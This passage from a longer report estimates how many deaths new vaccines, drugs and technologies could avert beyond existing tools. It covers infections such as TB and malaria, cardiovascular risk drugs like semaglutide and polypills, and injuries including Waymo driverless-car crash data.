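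RTS,S also works better when timed to the malaria season. In a trial of nearly 6,000 children in Burkina Faso and Mali, adding it to preventive drugs cut malaria episodes by 63 per cent and malaria deaths by 73 per cent compared with the drugs alone, though few children died in any group. About two dozen African countries had introduced one of the vaccines by late 2025.

A better malaria vaccine would probably target more than one form of the parasite. The RH5.1 vaccine, which acts on a protein the parasite needs to enter red blood cells, prevented 55 per cent of episodes over six months in one group of a phase 2 trial in Burkina Faso. New drugs also matter because parasites in parts of East Africa have become partly resistant to artemisinin, the basis of standard treatment. In a phase 3 trial reported in 2025, a combination containing ganaplacide, a new kind of drug, cured 97 per cent of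 patients, compared with 94 per cent for the standard combination.

### Tuberculosis: no known marker of protection

Tuberculosis killed 1.13 million people in 2025, including 137,000 who had HIV, according to allAfrica's *Tuberculose* (2026). The only licensed vaccine, BCG, is more than a century old. It protects infants and young children against the most severe forms but does little for the adults who spread the disease. Health services missed or failed to report 2.2 million of the people who fell ill in 2025, according to the Nigerian Tribune's *10.6 million people develop TB, 1.1 million die globally in 2025* (2026), which summarizes the WHO's latest tuberculosis report. A vaccine that worked in adults would protect people without health services having to find and diagnose them first.

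Vaccine developers usually look for a marker in the blood that shows whether a person is protected. Regulators approve each year's flu vaccines on antibody levels, without waiting to see who catches flu. Tuberculosis has no such marker. Scientists long assumed that protection came from T cells, which help to control infected cells. But MVA85A, a vaccine that raised T cell responses, gave no significant protection in a trial of 2,797 South African infants reported in 2013. Without a marker, developers have no quick way to choose between candidate vaccines, and have to vaccinate thousands of people and wait years for enough of them to fall ill.

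M72/AS01E, the leading tuberculosis vaccine candidate, shows how slow this is. It combines two proteins from the bacterium with an ingredient that strengthens the immune response. About 3,500 adults in Kenya, South Africa and Zambia who carried the bacterium without being ill received either two doses or a placebo. The Swaddle's *In Major Breakthrough, Experimental TB Vaccine First to Show Success* reported that the vaccine halved the number who developed the disease over three years. But there were only 39 cases, 13 among the vaccinated and 26 in the placebo group, so the true reduction could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 74 per cent.

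A phase 3 trial of a tuberculosis vaccine began in 2024 with about 20,000 participants and has no results yet. GSK, which developed the vaccine, has announced an agreement for the Serum Institute of India to manufacture it if the trial succeeds. Regulators could approve a first new tuberculosis vaccine by the end of the decade.

In the earlier trial, vaccinated people who had more IgG1, a type of antibody, six months in were less likely to develop tuberculosis, according to Treatment Action Group's *Research Round Up*, a report on a November 2026 conference. This surprised researchers who had expected T cells to matter most. The main analysis included only 13 cases among vaccinated people, so the link could be a coincidence, and the phase 3 trial should show whether it holds. If it does, developers could use blood tests on a few hundred people to compare new vaccines.

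Other candidates are less advanced or have done worse. The first mRNA vaccines against tuberculosis, made by the German company BioNTech, were safe in early trials and produced lasting immune responses, but these are weak evidence of protection because no known immune marker predicts it. In India, researchers gave VPM1002 (a modified BCG), Immuvac (made from killed bacteria) or a placebo to more than 12,700 people who lived with tuberculosis patients, and followed them for 38 months. Neither vaccine significantly reduced tuberculosis overall, according to The Tribune's *New TB vaccines are safe but offer limited protection*. VPM1002 was about 50 per cent effective against disease outside the lungs, but neither vaccine protected underweight people.

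Treatment is improving faster. WHO's *Global gains in tuberculosis response endangered by funding challenges* (2025) counted 29 tuberculosis drugs in clinical trials, up from 8 in 2015, along with 18 vaccine candidates. Treatment Action Group reports that in the CRUSH-TB trial a four-month course worked as well as the standard six-month one. In another trial, a six-month course for drug-resistant tuberculosis worked as well as an eighteen-month one and was safer. Shorter courses mostly improve delivery, by helping patients finish treatment.

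### Pneumonia, newborn sepsis and diarrhoea

Pneumonia kills more people than any other infection partly because it has so many causes. Pneumococcal vaccines cover at most about 20 of the roughly 100 types of pneumococcus. There is no vaccine for *Staphylococcus aureus* or *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, which killed about 424,000 and 176,000 people through pneumonia in 2021. Flu vaccines work moderately well and need updating every year. Many of the people who die are old, and antibiotics that kill the bacteria can't always save a frail patient whose lungs are already failing. Covid has become similar, and in 2023 it killed more people aged 85 to 89 than in any other five-year age group.

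Sepsis in newborns is hard to treat because doctors often can't identify the germ in time. They start with standard antibiotics, but in many African and South Asian hospitals the most common cause is *Klebsiella*, which often resists them. The NeoSep1 trial is comparing new combinations of older antibiotics in about 3,000 babies. Vaccinating pregnant women, who pass antibodies to the baby, could prevent some of these infections. A 2023 modelling study estimated that a *Klebsiella* vaccine given this way could avert about 80,000 newborn deaths a year, but no such vaccine has reached a late-stage trial.

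Rehydration works against diarrhoea whatever the cause, so new science has less to add. Rotavirus vaccines are much less effective in the poorest countries than in rich ones, and no widely licensed vaccine exists against *Shigella* or norovirus, two other common causes. Better vaccines would help most where a sick child is unlikely to receive fluids in time.

### Drug-resistant infection

Except in the case of tuberculosis, resistance has no row of its own in the table because it is not an underlying cause of death. A death from resistant pneumonia, for example, counts under pneumonia.

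Researchers in the Global Burden of Disease network estimated in *The Lancet* in 2024 that 1.14 million fewer people would have died in 2021 if every antibiotic-resistant infection had been treatable with ordinary drugs. These are the deaths attributable to resistance. They also estimated that 4.71 million fewer people would have died if nobody had caught those infections at all. The smaller figure is the right one for estimating what new antibiotics could do, since even a perfect antibiotic leaves people at risk from the infection itself.

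The same researchers forecast that a steady supply of new drugs against Gram-negative bacteria (a large group, including *Klebsiella*, with an outer membrane that keeps many drugs out) would avert about 11 million deaths between 2025 and 2050, or some 430,000 a year. Better care for severe infections and wider access to antibiotics would avert 92 million over the same period, about eight times as many, even in the field where the need for new drugs seems most obvious.

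### What machine learning has found so far

Machine learning has made the search for antibiotics cheaper. In 2020 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested whether 2,335 compounds stopped the bacterium *E. coli* from growing, and trained a neural network to predict the result from a compound's chemical structure. They used the network to rank about 6,000 compounds that had been studied for other purposes, and 51 of the 99 they chose from the top of the list worked in the laboratory. One of them, a failed diabetes drug that they named halicin, cured infected mice and had a structure unlike those of existing antibiotics. The team then used the network to search more than 100 million compounds and found eight more that worked.

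A similar method produced abaucin, which acts against *Acinetobacter baumannii*, a dangerous hospital germ, and almost nothing else. In 2025 another MIT team used generative models to design molecules that no chemical library contained. The team synthesized 24 of more than 36 million candidates, and 7 killed bacteria selectively. One worked in mice against drug-resistant gonorrhoea and another against MRSA, a resistant form of *Staphylococcus aureus*. By the end of 2025 none of these drugs had entered a human trial. Most antibiotics that work in mice never reach patients, because they are toxic or don't reach the infection at a high enough dose.

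AI's main contribution to vaccine design is predicting the shapes of proteins, which used to take months or years of laboratory work to determine. Scientists at Oxford used AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's prediction program, and X-ray data to work out the shape of Pfs48/45, a protein that the malaria parasite needs to reproduce in mosquitoes. Vaccines containing part of that protein are in early human trials, although researchers designed them before they had its full structure.

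The development of vaccines against RSV, a virus that causes pneumonia in babies, shows how much knowing a protein's structure can help. A trial vaccine in the 1960s made the illness worse, and progress stalled for decades. In 2013, American government scientists used X-rays to determine the shape that a key viral protein has before the virus enters a cell. Vaccines based on that shape were approved in 2023, and one, given during pregnancy, prevented about 82 per cent of severe RSV illness in babies' first three months. AI might now shorten the work of finding such a structure, but most of the ten years from structure to approval went on design, manufacture and trials.

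Researchers used computers to design a particle that activates the rare immune cells that can develop to produce broadly effective antibodies against HIV. In a phase 1 trial, it activated these cells in 35 of 36 volunteers. This is only the first step of a vaccine. Several further doses would have to guide the cells towards making the right antibodies, and nobody has yet shown that the whole sequence protects people.

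### Why a new antibiotic earns little

Even a good antibiotic may never earn back the cost of developing it. Doctors hold a new one in reserve so that bacteria are less likely to become resistant to it. Patients take it for a week or two, while people take blood pressure drugs for decades. Old antibiotics still cure most infections for a few dollars, which limits the price hospitals will accept. The American company Achaogen won approval for plazomicin, a drug against resistant infections, in June 2018 and went bankrupt in April 2019 after selling less than a million dollars' worth in its first months.

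Even if AI made discovering a new antibiotic free, a company would still have to pay for trials and manufacturing out of very small sales, which limits how much AI can do by itself. One remedy is to pay companies for keeping the drug available instead of for the amount doctors use. England's health service began doing so in 2022, with fixed yearly payments of up to £10 million for each of two antibiotics. Companies have mostly waited for larger markets to follow. The WHO counted 90 antibacterial products in human trials in 2025, down from 97 in 2023, and judged only 15 of the 90 innovative.

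### Deaths that need new tools

Forecasts for a single new product usually count every death it would avert, including those that existing medicine could have prevented. Gavi, the alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries, estimates that new tuberculosis vaccines could save up to 7.3 million lives between 2030 and 2050, or about 350,000 a year (allAfrica, *New 'Blockbuster' Tuberculosis Vaccines Could Save Seven Million Lives by 2050*, 2026). But most people who die of tuberculosis have strains that ordinary drugs cure, so most of those lives already belong in the delivery gap. If delivery does not improve, a new vaccine would still save them, and the estimate below would be too low. WHO argues in *TB research and innovation* (2025) that countries can reach its 2035 targets, which include 95 per cent fewer tuberculosis deaths than in 2015, only with a breakthrough such as a new vaccine.

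Existing tools would leave 2.3 to 3.8 million deaths, which the second column of the table divides by cause. That division is a judgement. The last two columns are estimates of how many of those deaths new vaccines, drugs and tests could avert if they reached everyone.

| Cause | Left by existing tools (millions) | New tools avert, low | New tools avert, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia and other lower respiratory infections | 0.7–1.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
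| Neonatal disorders, including sepsis | 0.4–0.6 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| Covid-19 | 0.4–0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Tuberculosis | 0.15–0.3 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Diarrhoeal diseases | 0.1–0.3 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| HIV | 0.1–0.2 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Malaria | 0.1–0.2 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Others in this group | 0.35–0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| **Total** | **2.3–3.8** | **0.9** | **3.0** |

The low estimate assumes that new tools prevent about 40 per cent of the remaining deaths, a little below the efficacy of M72/AS01E in its first large trial. The high estimate assumes about 80 per cent, close to the RSV vaccine's efficacy against severe illness in young babies. On these assumptions, new tools against infections and the other causes in this group could avert roughly one to three million deaths a year beyond what existing tools would, or 2 to 5 per cent of the world's total. Pneumonia and covid account for nearly half of the high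 estimate, and many of the people they kill are very old, so preventing these deaths would add fewer years of life than preventing the same number among younger people.

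## Drugs against the harm of smoking, obesity and high blood pressure

About 19 million people a year die of noncommunicable disease before age 70, and smoking, excess weight, high blood sugar and high blood pressure contribute to about half of those deaths. Cause-of-death tables don't list these risks, so researchers use statistical models to estimate how many deaths to assign to each risk factor. These are called attributable deaths.

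### How a model assigns deaths to a risk

The population attributable fraction is the share of deaths from a disease that would not have happened if nobody had been exposed to the risk. In the simplest case it depends on the proportion of people exposed, p, and the relative risk, RR, which is how many times likelier exposed people are to die of the disease:

attributable fraction = p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1))

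American men who smoke are 21 times as likely to die of lung cancer as men who never smoked, according to Our World in Data's *How do researchers estimate the death toll caused by each risk factor* (2023). Suppose 3,000 of a town's 10,000 men smoke, and lung cancer kills one non-smoker in a thousand. It then kills 7 non-smokers and 63 smokers. If nobody had smoked, 10 men would have died instead of 70, so the share of deaths attributable to smoking, called the attributable fraction, is 60/70, or 86 per cent.

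The fractions of deaths attributed to different risks can add up to more than 100 per cent. Suppose smoking and high blood pressure each multiply the risk of a fatal heart attack by four, and a town has four groups of 1,000 people.

| Group | Deaths now | If nobody smoked | If nobody had high blood pressure | With neither risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither risk | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Smoking only | 40 | 10 | 40 | 10 |
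| High blood pressure only | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Both | 160 | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| **Total** | **250** | **100** | **100** | **40** |

Smoking accounts for 150 of the 250 deaths, and high blood pressure also accounts for 150. Most of the people who died with both risks would have lived if either one had been absent, so they are included in both counts. Removing both risks would have saved 210 people, not 300.

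The Global Burden of Disease study uses a more elaborate version, which compares each population's exposure with the level that carries the least risk. For systolic blood pressure, the higher number in a reading, that level is 105 to 115. Most doctors diagnose high blood pressure at 140, or 130 in the United States. For body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres), the level is 20 to 22.5, while obesity starts at 30. *Global, Regional, and National Burden of Cardiovascular Diseases and Risk Factors* (2025) notes that the harm attributed to a risk does not necessarily match the thresholds for treating it. Many deaths attributed to high blood pressure are therefore among people whose doctors would have called their readings normal.

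### The toll in 2023

*Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (2025) attributes 45.5 per cent of the world's death and disability in 2023 (years lost to early death plus years spent ill) to 88 modifiable risks. Behavioural risks account for 28.9 per cent, metabolic risks for 18.1 per cent and environmental risks for 16.0 per cent. These shares add up to more than 45.5 per cent because some death and disability is attributed to more than one kind of risk.

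| Risk | Share of all death and disability, 2023 | Share at ages 50 to 69 | Change in age-standardised rate since 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 8.4% | 13.3% | −15% |
| Smoking | 5.8% | 11.2% | −25% |
| High blood sugar | 5.8% | 9.6% | +6% (could be zero) |
| High body mass index | 4.9% | 8.8% | +11% |

High blood pressure ranks first among the 88 risks, just ahead of particulate air pollution. The figures for ages 50 to 69 come from the paper's *Supplementary appendix 3* (2025).

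Counts of deaths are a little older or less exact. Our World in Data attributes almost 11 million deaths in 2019 to high blood pressure. Nukta, a news site, reports a *Lancet* estimate of about 8 million smoking-related deaths in 2023, including 1.66 million from second-hand smoke. The WHO attributes 3.7 million deaths in 2021 to high body mass index. It also counts about four million deaths from diabetes, kidney disease caused by diabetes, and the 11 per cent of heart and artery deaths that it attributes to high blood sugar. Adding all these figures together would count many people two or three times.

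### Does "behaviour" put a death beyond medicine?

New science might prevent some deaths from smoking and overeating even if people's habits don't change. An attributable fraction describes one way deaths could have been avoided, and there is usually more than one. A smoker with high blood pressure who dies of a stroke at 62 might have lived if he had quit smoking or if he had taken two cheap pills a day.

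Drugs can also change the biology behind the behaviour. Nicotine acts on particular receptors in the brain, and hormones from the gut help control appetite. Blood pressure depends on genes, kidneys and age as well as on salt and exercise. The claim is partly right, though, because taking a pill every day for thirty years is also a behaviour, and many people don't keep it up.

The table lists some of the main trials. The last column matters most here, because a drug can lower weight or prevent heart attacks without measurably reducing deaths.

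| Trial | Treatment | People | Length | Main result | Deaths from any cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPRINT (2015) | Blood pressure target of 120 instead of 140 | 9,361 | 3.3 years | 25% fewer major heart and artery events | 27% fewer |
| TIPS-3 (2021) | Polypill | 5,713 | 4.6 years | 21% fewer events | No clear difference |
| SECURE (2022) | Polypill after a heart attack | 2,499 | 3 years | 24% fewer events | No difference |
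| SELECT (2023) | Semaglutide | 17,604 | 3.3 years | 20% fewer events | 19% fewer |
| FLOW (2024) | Semaglutide, in diabetes with kidney disease | 3,533 | 3.4 years | 24% fewer major kidney events and related deaths | 20% fewer |
| STEP 1 (2021) | Semaglutide | 1,961 | 68 weeks | 15% weight loss, against 2% | Too short to show |
| EAGLES (2016) | Varenicline | 8,144 | 24 weeks | 22% stayed off cigarettes, against 9% | Too short to show |
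| ORCA-2 (2023) | Cytisine | 810 | 24 weeks | 21% stayed off cigarettes, against 5% | Too short to show |

### Blood pressure pills and polypills

High blood pressure damages artery walls until they clog or burst. It accounts for about half of the world's death and disability from heart and artery disease, based on figures in *Global, Regional, and National Burden of Cardiovascular Diseases and Risk Factors*. According to *Global, Regional, and National Burden of Stroke*, 4.1 million people aged 45 and over died of strokes attributable to it in 2021, more than half of all stroke deaths. The standard drugs are decades old. Some make the kidneys excrete more salt and water, some block a hormone that narrows the arteries, and others relax the muscle in artery walls.

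Blood pressure drugs have the strongest evidence of preventing deaths of any drugs in this section. A 2016 analysis in *The Lancet*, which pooled 123 trials with about 614,000 participants, found that each 10-point reduction in systolic pressure lowered deaths from all causes by 13 per cent and strokes by 27 per cent. In the SPRINT trial, patients in the intensive group took about one more drug each than the others, and 155 of them died, compared with 210 in the other group. The researchers stopped the trial early because the results were so good, and stopping early for that reason tends to exaggerate a benefit.

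A polypill combines low doses of several drugs in one tablet, usually two or three for blood pressure, a statin to lower cholesterol, and sometimes aspirin. A health worker can prescribe the same tablet to nearly everyone above a certain risk, without adjusting doses over many visits. In the PolyIran trial, 6,838 people in rural Iran were offered either a polypill or advice alone for five years, and those offered the pill had 34 per cent fewer major heart and artery events. In a pooled analysis of three trials, covering 18,162 people without heart disease at the start, those assigned combination treatment had 35 per cent fewer deaths from heart and artery disease.

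The effect on deaths from all causes is less certain. In SECURE, a third fewer patients on the polypill died of heart and artery disease, but more of them died of other causes, so total deaths were almost the same in both groups. The excess of other deaths may be due to chance, since the trial was small for measuring deaths.

A much larger trial in China used existing drugs, given as separate pills. Village health workers in 163 villages adjusted patients' drugs according to a simple protocol, under doctors' supervision, while another 163 villages continued with usual care. Among nearly 34,000 people with high blood pressure, deaths from all causes were 15 per cent lower over three years in the villages where health workers adjusted the drugs.

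### Semaglutide

Semaglutide imitates GLP-1, a hormone that the gut releases after a meal. It reduces appetite, slows stomach emptying and raises insulin when blood sugar is high. People inject it once a week, and in December 2025 American regulators also approved it as a daily pill for weight loss.

SELECT enrolled people aged 45 or over who were overweight and had heart or artery disease, but not diabetes. Of those on semaglutide, 375 died, compared with 458 on placebo. That is about one death averted for every 106 people treated for more than three years. The difference in heart and artery deaths narrowly missed statistical significance, so under the trial's rules the researchers could not formally test the difference in all deaths. FLOW found a reduction of similar size in all deaths in a different group of patients, which makes the result more believable.

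Both trials studied people who were already ill. A healthy 35-year-old with obesity has a much lower risk of dying in the next three years, so a trial in such people would have to be far larger or longer to show an effect on deaths. A later analysis of SELECT found that patients benefited about equally however much weight they lost, and that smaller waists explained only about a third of the reduction in heart attacks and strokes. The number of deaths attributable to high body mass index is therefore a poor guide to how many semaglutide could prevent, and could be too low or too high.

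In September 2025 the WHO added semaglutide and similar drugs to its list of essential medicines for people with diabetes who also have heart disease, kidney disease or obesity. That December it published its first guideline on using them for obesity. The guideline recommends long-term treatment for adults, except during pregnancy. The recommendation is conditional because the drugs are expensive, health systems are unprepared, and researchers know little about the effects of taking the drugs for many years or of stopping them. The WHO expected that by 2030 the drugs would reach fewer than one in ten of the people who could benefit.

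Price may become less of an obstacle. Researchers including staff of Médecins Sans Frontières estimated in 2024 that manufacturers could sell a month's supply of semaglutide for less than five dollars and still make a profit. The American list price was then close to a thousand dollars. The main patent expired in India and China in March 2026, and Indian companies had prepared cheaper versions.

### Varenicline and cytisine

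Varenicline weakly activates the brain receptors that nicotine stimulates. This eases craving, and because the drug occupies the receptors, a cigarette gives less pleasure. Cytisine, a plant compound that eastern European doctors have prescribed since the 1960s, works much the same way and costs less. The WHO has recommended both since 2024.

In EAGLES, 78 of every 100 smokers who received varenicline had never stopped or were smoking again within six months. The drug still produced about 12 more quitters per 100 than placebo, a larger gain than nicotine patches produced.

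None of the varenicline or cytisine trials lasted long enough to measure deaths. The best evidence that helping people quit saves lives comes from the Lung Health Study, which assigned 5,887 American and Canadian smokers with early lung disease to ten weeks of counselling and nicotine gum or to usual care. Five years later, 22 per cent of the first group had quit for good, against 5 per cent of the others. After fourteen and a half years, the death rate was 15 per cent lower in the group offered help, counting the majority who went on smoking. If varenicline gets at least as many people to quit, it should have a similar effect, but nobody has shown this directly.

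### Newer and longer-acting drugs

Trials of most new drugs for blood pressure and cholesterol have so far shown only that the drugs lower those measures. Baxdrostat blocks the production of aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. In a trial of 796 people whose blood pressure stayed high despite taking two or more drugs, it lowered systolic pressure by nearly 10 points more than a placebo over twelve weeks. Based on the pooled estimate from older drugs, a 10-point drop should reduce deaths by about 13 per cent, if baxdrostat has no unexpected harms.

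Zilebesiran stops the liver making a protein that the body needs to raise blood pressure, and one injection works for about six months. In an early trial, the drug lowered blood pressure by around 15 points. A later trial in people already taking other drugs missed its main target in 2025. Its developers have since started a trial of about 11,000 people to count heart attacks, strokes and deaths.

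Evolocumab, injected every two weeks, lowers cholesterol by helping the liver clear it from the blood. In VESALIUS-CV, reported in November 2025, 12,257 people with diabetes or narrowed arteries but no previous heart attack or stroke took evolocumab or a placebo for about four and a half years. Those on the drug had 25 per cent fewer heart attacks, strokes and deaths from heart disease. About 20 per cent fewer died of any cause, although the trial was not designed to test that. Inclisiran acts on the same pathway and needs only two injections a year, but the large trials measuring its effect on deaths were still running at the end of 2025. A one-time treatment that edits a liver gene, and is meant to last for life, cut cholesterol by about half at the highest dose in a first trial of 15 people.

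### Why cheap pills leave most blood pressure uncontrolled

About 1.3 billion adults have high blood pressure. According to WHO estimates quoted in a European commentary on the 2025 American blood-pressure guideline, 54 per cent of them have been diagnosed, 42 per cent are treated and 20 per cent have it under control. So 46 per cent don't know they have it, 12 per cent know but take nothing, and 22 per cent take drugs that don't work well enough. A more powerful drug would mainly help the 22 per cent. Generic pills that cost a few dollars a year would be enough for most of the untreated, but the 46 per cent first need someone to measure their blood pressure.

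High blood pressure usually causes no symptoms, so treating it doesn't make patients feel better, and the drugs can cause dizziness or coughing. An analysis of 376,000 patients found that only 57 per cent took their heart drugs as prescribed over a typical period of two years. Combining the drugs in one pill helps somewhat. In the UMPIRE trial, 86 per cent of people given a polypill were still taking their drugs regularly after 15 months, compared with 65 per cent of those on separate pills, but the polypill group's systolic pressure was only 2.6 points lower.

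The benefit also ends when treatment stops. After the SPRINT trial, blood pressure in the intensive group rose again and the difference in death rates disappeared within a few years. Among 125,000 Americans who started semaglutide or a similar drug, 65 per cent of those without diabetes had stopped within a year. In an extension of STEP 1, people who stopped regained two thirds of the lost weight over the following year.

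Long-acting drugs could help more than their effect on blood pressure suggests, because patients would have only two injections a year to remember. They would still need a diagnosis and a clinic that stocks the drug.

Part of the harm from smoking is permanent. A 2013 American study led by Jha found that lifelong smokers lose at least ten years of life. Those who quit between 25 and 34 got back nearly all of it, and those who quit between 45 and 54 got back about six years. IHME, the institute that runs the Global Burden of Disease study, forecast that if everyone had stopped smoking in 2023, life expectancy in 2050 would be 1.5 years higher for men and 0.4 years higher for women. This would avoid the loss of up to 2.04 billion years of life by 2050. That is about 75 million a year, or roughly 4 per cent of the current yearly loss.

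### Deaths before 70 that better drugs could avert

The estimate below covers three groups of people who die before 70. Heart and artery disease kills 6.3 million of them a year, assuming that people who die of it before 70 lose an average of 38 years of life and those who die later lose 12, as with noncommunicable disease generally. Diabetes and kidney disease kill about 1.5 million. Cancers and lung disease caused by smoking kill about 2 million, assuming smoking kills roughly four million people a year in these ways and nearly half are under 70.

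For heart and artery disease, the low estimate assumes that a quarter of the people who die already had treatment, and that today's drugs would cut deaths among the rest by 35 per cent, as in the pooled polypill trials. The high estimate assumes that people take several drugs reliably and that this halves deaths. For diabetes and kidney disease, the estimated reduction in deaths is 20 to 40 per cent, starting from the FLOW result. For smoking, varenicline produces about 12 extra quitters per 100 people who try it, and quitting in middle age undoes about 60 per cent of the harm. Varenicline would therefore avert some 0.1 million deaths, or perhaps 0.3 million if smokers try repeatedly.

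Better drugs can avert only the remaining deaths. The low estimate is based on one new drug that lowers deaths by a fifth, as semaglutide and evolocumab did in their trials. The high estimate is based on two such drugs acting independently, together lowering deaths by 36 per cent. For smoking, the low estimate is based on another drug about as good as varenicline, and the high estimate on a drug that enables half of smokers to quit.

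| Cause of death before 70 | Deaths (millions) | Today's drugs, if people took them | Better drugs, in addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart and artery disease | 6.3 | 1.7–3.2 | 0.6–1.7 |
| Diabetes and kidney disease | 1.5 | 0.3–0.6 | 0.2–0.4 |
| Cancers and lung disease caused by smoking | 2 | 0.1–0.3 | 0.1–0.5 |
| **Total** | **about 10** | **about 2–4** | **about 0.9–2.6** |

The 2 to 4 million deaths are part of the delivery gap, which is 6 to 12 million deaths from noncommunicable disease before 70. The gap also includes any death that a twice-yearly injection would avert only because the patient would have forgotten a pill. The table assumes that nobody eats better or exercises more, and that smokers quit only with the help of a drug. It leaves out about nine million people who die before 70 of other noncommunicable diseases, including most cancers.

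On these assumptions, better drugs could avert roughly 0.9 to 2.6 million deaths before age 70 each year, or 1.5 to 4 per cent of all deaths worldwide. Nearly two thirds of the high estimate comes from heart and artery disease. That part depends on new drugs reducing deaths by as much as the best recent ones did, in patients who already take everything available today.

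## Injuries, polluted air and unsafe water

Injuries killed 4.87 million people in 2023. Better drugs would save few people with fatal injuries, and laws, engineering and emergency surgery have done most to lower the death rate. The table gives counts from Naghavi and colleagues.

| Cause | Deaths in 2023 (thousands) | Change in age-standardised rate since 2000 | Years lost per death |
|---|---|---|---|
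| Road crashes | 1,344 | −26% | 50 |
| Falls | 857 | −3% (could be zero) | 25 |
| Suicide | 767 | −36% | 45 |
| Homicide | 436 | −29% | 55 |
| Drowning | 291 | −48% | 58 |
| War and terrorism | 159 | +19% | 61 |
| Others, including burns, choking, snakebite and natural disasters | 1,021 | varies | 47 |
| **All injuries** | **4,875** | **−26%** | **45** |

The WHO estimates that 92 per cent of road deaths and drownings, more than 80 per cent of fatal falls and 73 per cent of suicides occur in low- and middle-income countries. Those countries have about five sixths of the world's people, so the suicide rate is higher in rich countries. Road crashes kill more people aged 5 to 29 than any other cause. Most homicide victims are young men, and homicide rates are highest in Latin America and the Caribbean. Falls mainly kill old people, and yearly deaths from them have risen by 76 per cent since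 2000 as populations have aged.

War deaths are the most geographically concentrated. About half of those since 1995 occurred in North Africa and the Middle East, which have less than 8 per cent of the world's people. In 2023 Palestine had the highest rate, at 386 per 100,000 people, more than five times the second-highest rate, in Ukraine.

### What has lowered the death rates

Swedish researchers derived a rule from changes in speed limits that the number of fatal crashes varies with roughly the fourth power of average speed. Cutting speeds by 10 per cent therefore prevents about a third of fatal crashes, since 0.9⁴ is 0.66. Sweden also put cable barriers down the middle of many rural roads, and deaths on those roads fell by more than three quarters. Vietnam made motorcyclists wear helmets from December 2007. Most riders complied almost at once, and the risk of dying in a crash fell by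 about 18 per cent. Speed limits and helmet laws cost little compared with barriers, and mostly need governments willing to enforce them.

Survival after an injury depends on how soon someone can stop the bleeding. In a comparison from the 1990s, 35 per cent of seriously injured people died in Seattle, 55 per cent in Monterrey in Mexico and 63 per cent in Kumasi in Ghana. The surgeon Charles Mock and colleagues later estimated that poorer countries could avert 1.7 to 2 million deaths a year if their patients survived serious injuries as often as those in rich countries. Poorer countries lack ambulances, blood and trained staff, all of which cost money. Research has helped a little. In a trial of about 20,000 bleeding patients, reported in 2010, the inexpensive drug tranexamic acid lowered the death rate from 16.0 to 14.5 per cent.

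Restricting the means of suicide prevents deaths because many people act on impulse and do not try again by another method. Sri Lanka banned its most poisonous pesticides in stages, and its suicide rate fell by about 70 per cent between 1995 and 2015, with no clear loss of crops. When the Israeli army stopped soldiers taking their rifles home at weekends, suicides among them fell by 40 per cent. Gun limits have also reduced homicide. In the 1990s the Colombian cities of Cali and Bogotá banned carrying guns on certain weekends and holidays, and homicide rates were 13 to 14 per cent lower while the bans applied. Politics is the main barrier to both kinds of restriction.

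Village crèches in Bangladesh have reduced drowning among young children by looking after them while their parents work. Children who attended were more than 80 per cent less likely to drown. The barrier here is mostly money to pay the carers.

Lack of knowledge matters most for falls. Balance and strength exercises reduce falls among older people by about a quarter, and existing bone drugs prevent about 40 per cent of hip fractures in women with weak bones. Better treatments for frailty could help more. The almost flat death rate from falls suggests that no country has a very good remedy yet.

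### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the clearest case of new technology that could prevent many injuries. The best evidence comes from Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent, Alphabet, that runs driverless taxis in American cities. Its researchers compare the cars' crash rates with those of all human drivers on similar roads in the same areas.

*Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, was the first of Waymo's peer-reviewed studies to cover millions of driverless miles. Over 7.14 million miles, the cars had 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, compared with about 2.8 for human drivers, but their rate was based on only three crashes. A larger study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, covered 56.7 million miles. It found that the cars had 85 per cent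 fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers (95 per cent confidence interval about 40 to 99 per cent) and 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions (87 to 99 per cent).

Waymo has since published figures up to June 2026, covering 271.3 million miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco area.

| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
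|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Crashes with any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts follow from the reductions that Waymo reports. The intervals treat crashes as independent random events, so they account for chance but not for bias in the comparison. For example, Waymo adjusts the human injury rate upward because American drivers don't report about a third of injury crashes to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74 per cent. The comparison also ignores the time of day and doesn't cover motorways or snow. The cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

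The newness of Waymo's cars explains little of the difference. In a study of 25 million miles with the insurer Swiss Re, Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90 per cent fewer than people driving recent models. TechSpot reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, found that the cars crashed 68 per cent less often than human drivers. They did slightly worse than humans in Austin, where Waymo was still testing and had driven few miles. Waymo lists the institute among its research partners, but the institute did its own analysis.

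None of this yet measures deaths directly. At the American rate of about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would average about three deaths over Waymo's total distance, so even no deaths would barely be distinguishable from luck. Waymo has simulated real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. A simulation by the manufacturer is weaker evidence than a count from the road, but the fall in serious injuries suggests that deaths would fall too.

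The larger uncertainty is whether the results would hold where most road deaths occur. The United States has only about 3 per cent of the world's road deaths. Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists account for 60 per cent of road deaths worldwide. Waymo's injury crashes with pedestrians were 93 per cent below the human rate, so driverless cars could protect many people outside them, but they would not help a motorcyclist who skids on a bad road in rural Uganda. Mapping roads in advance is also harder where markings are missing and cars share the road with carts and animals.

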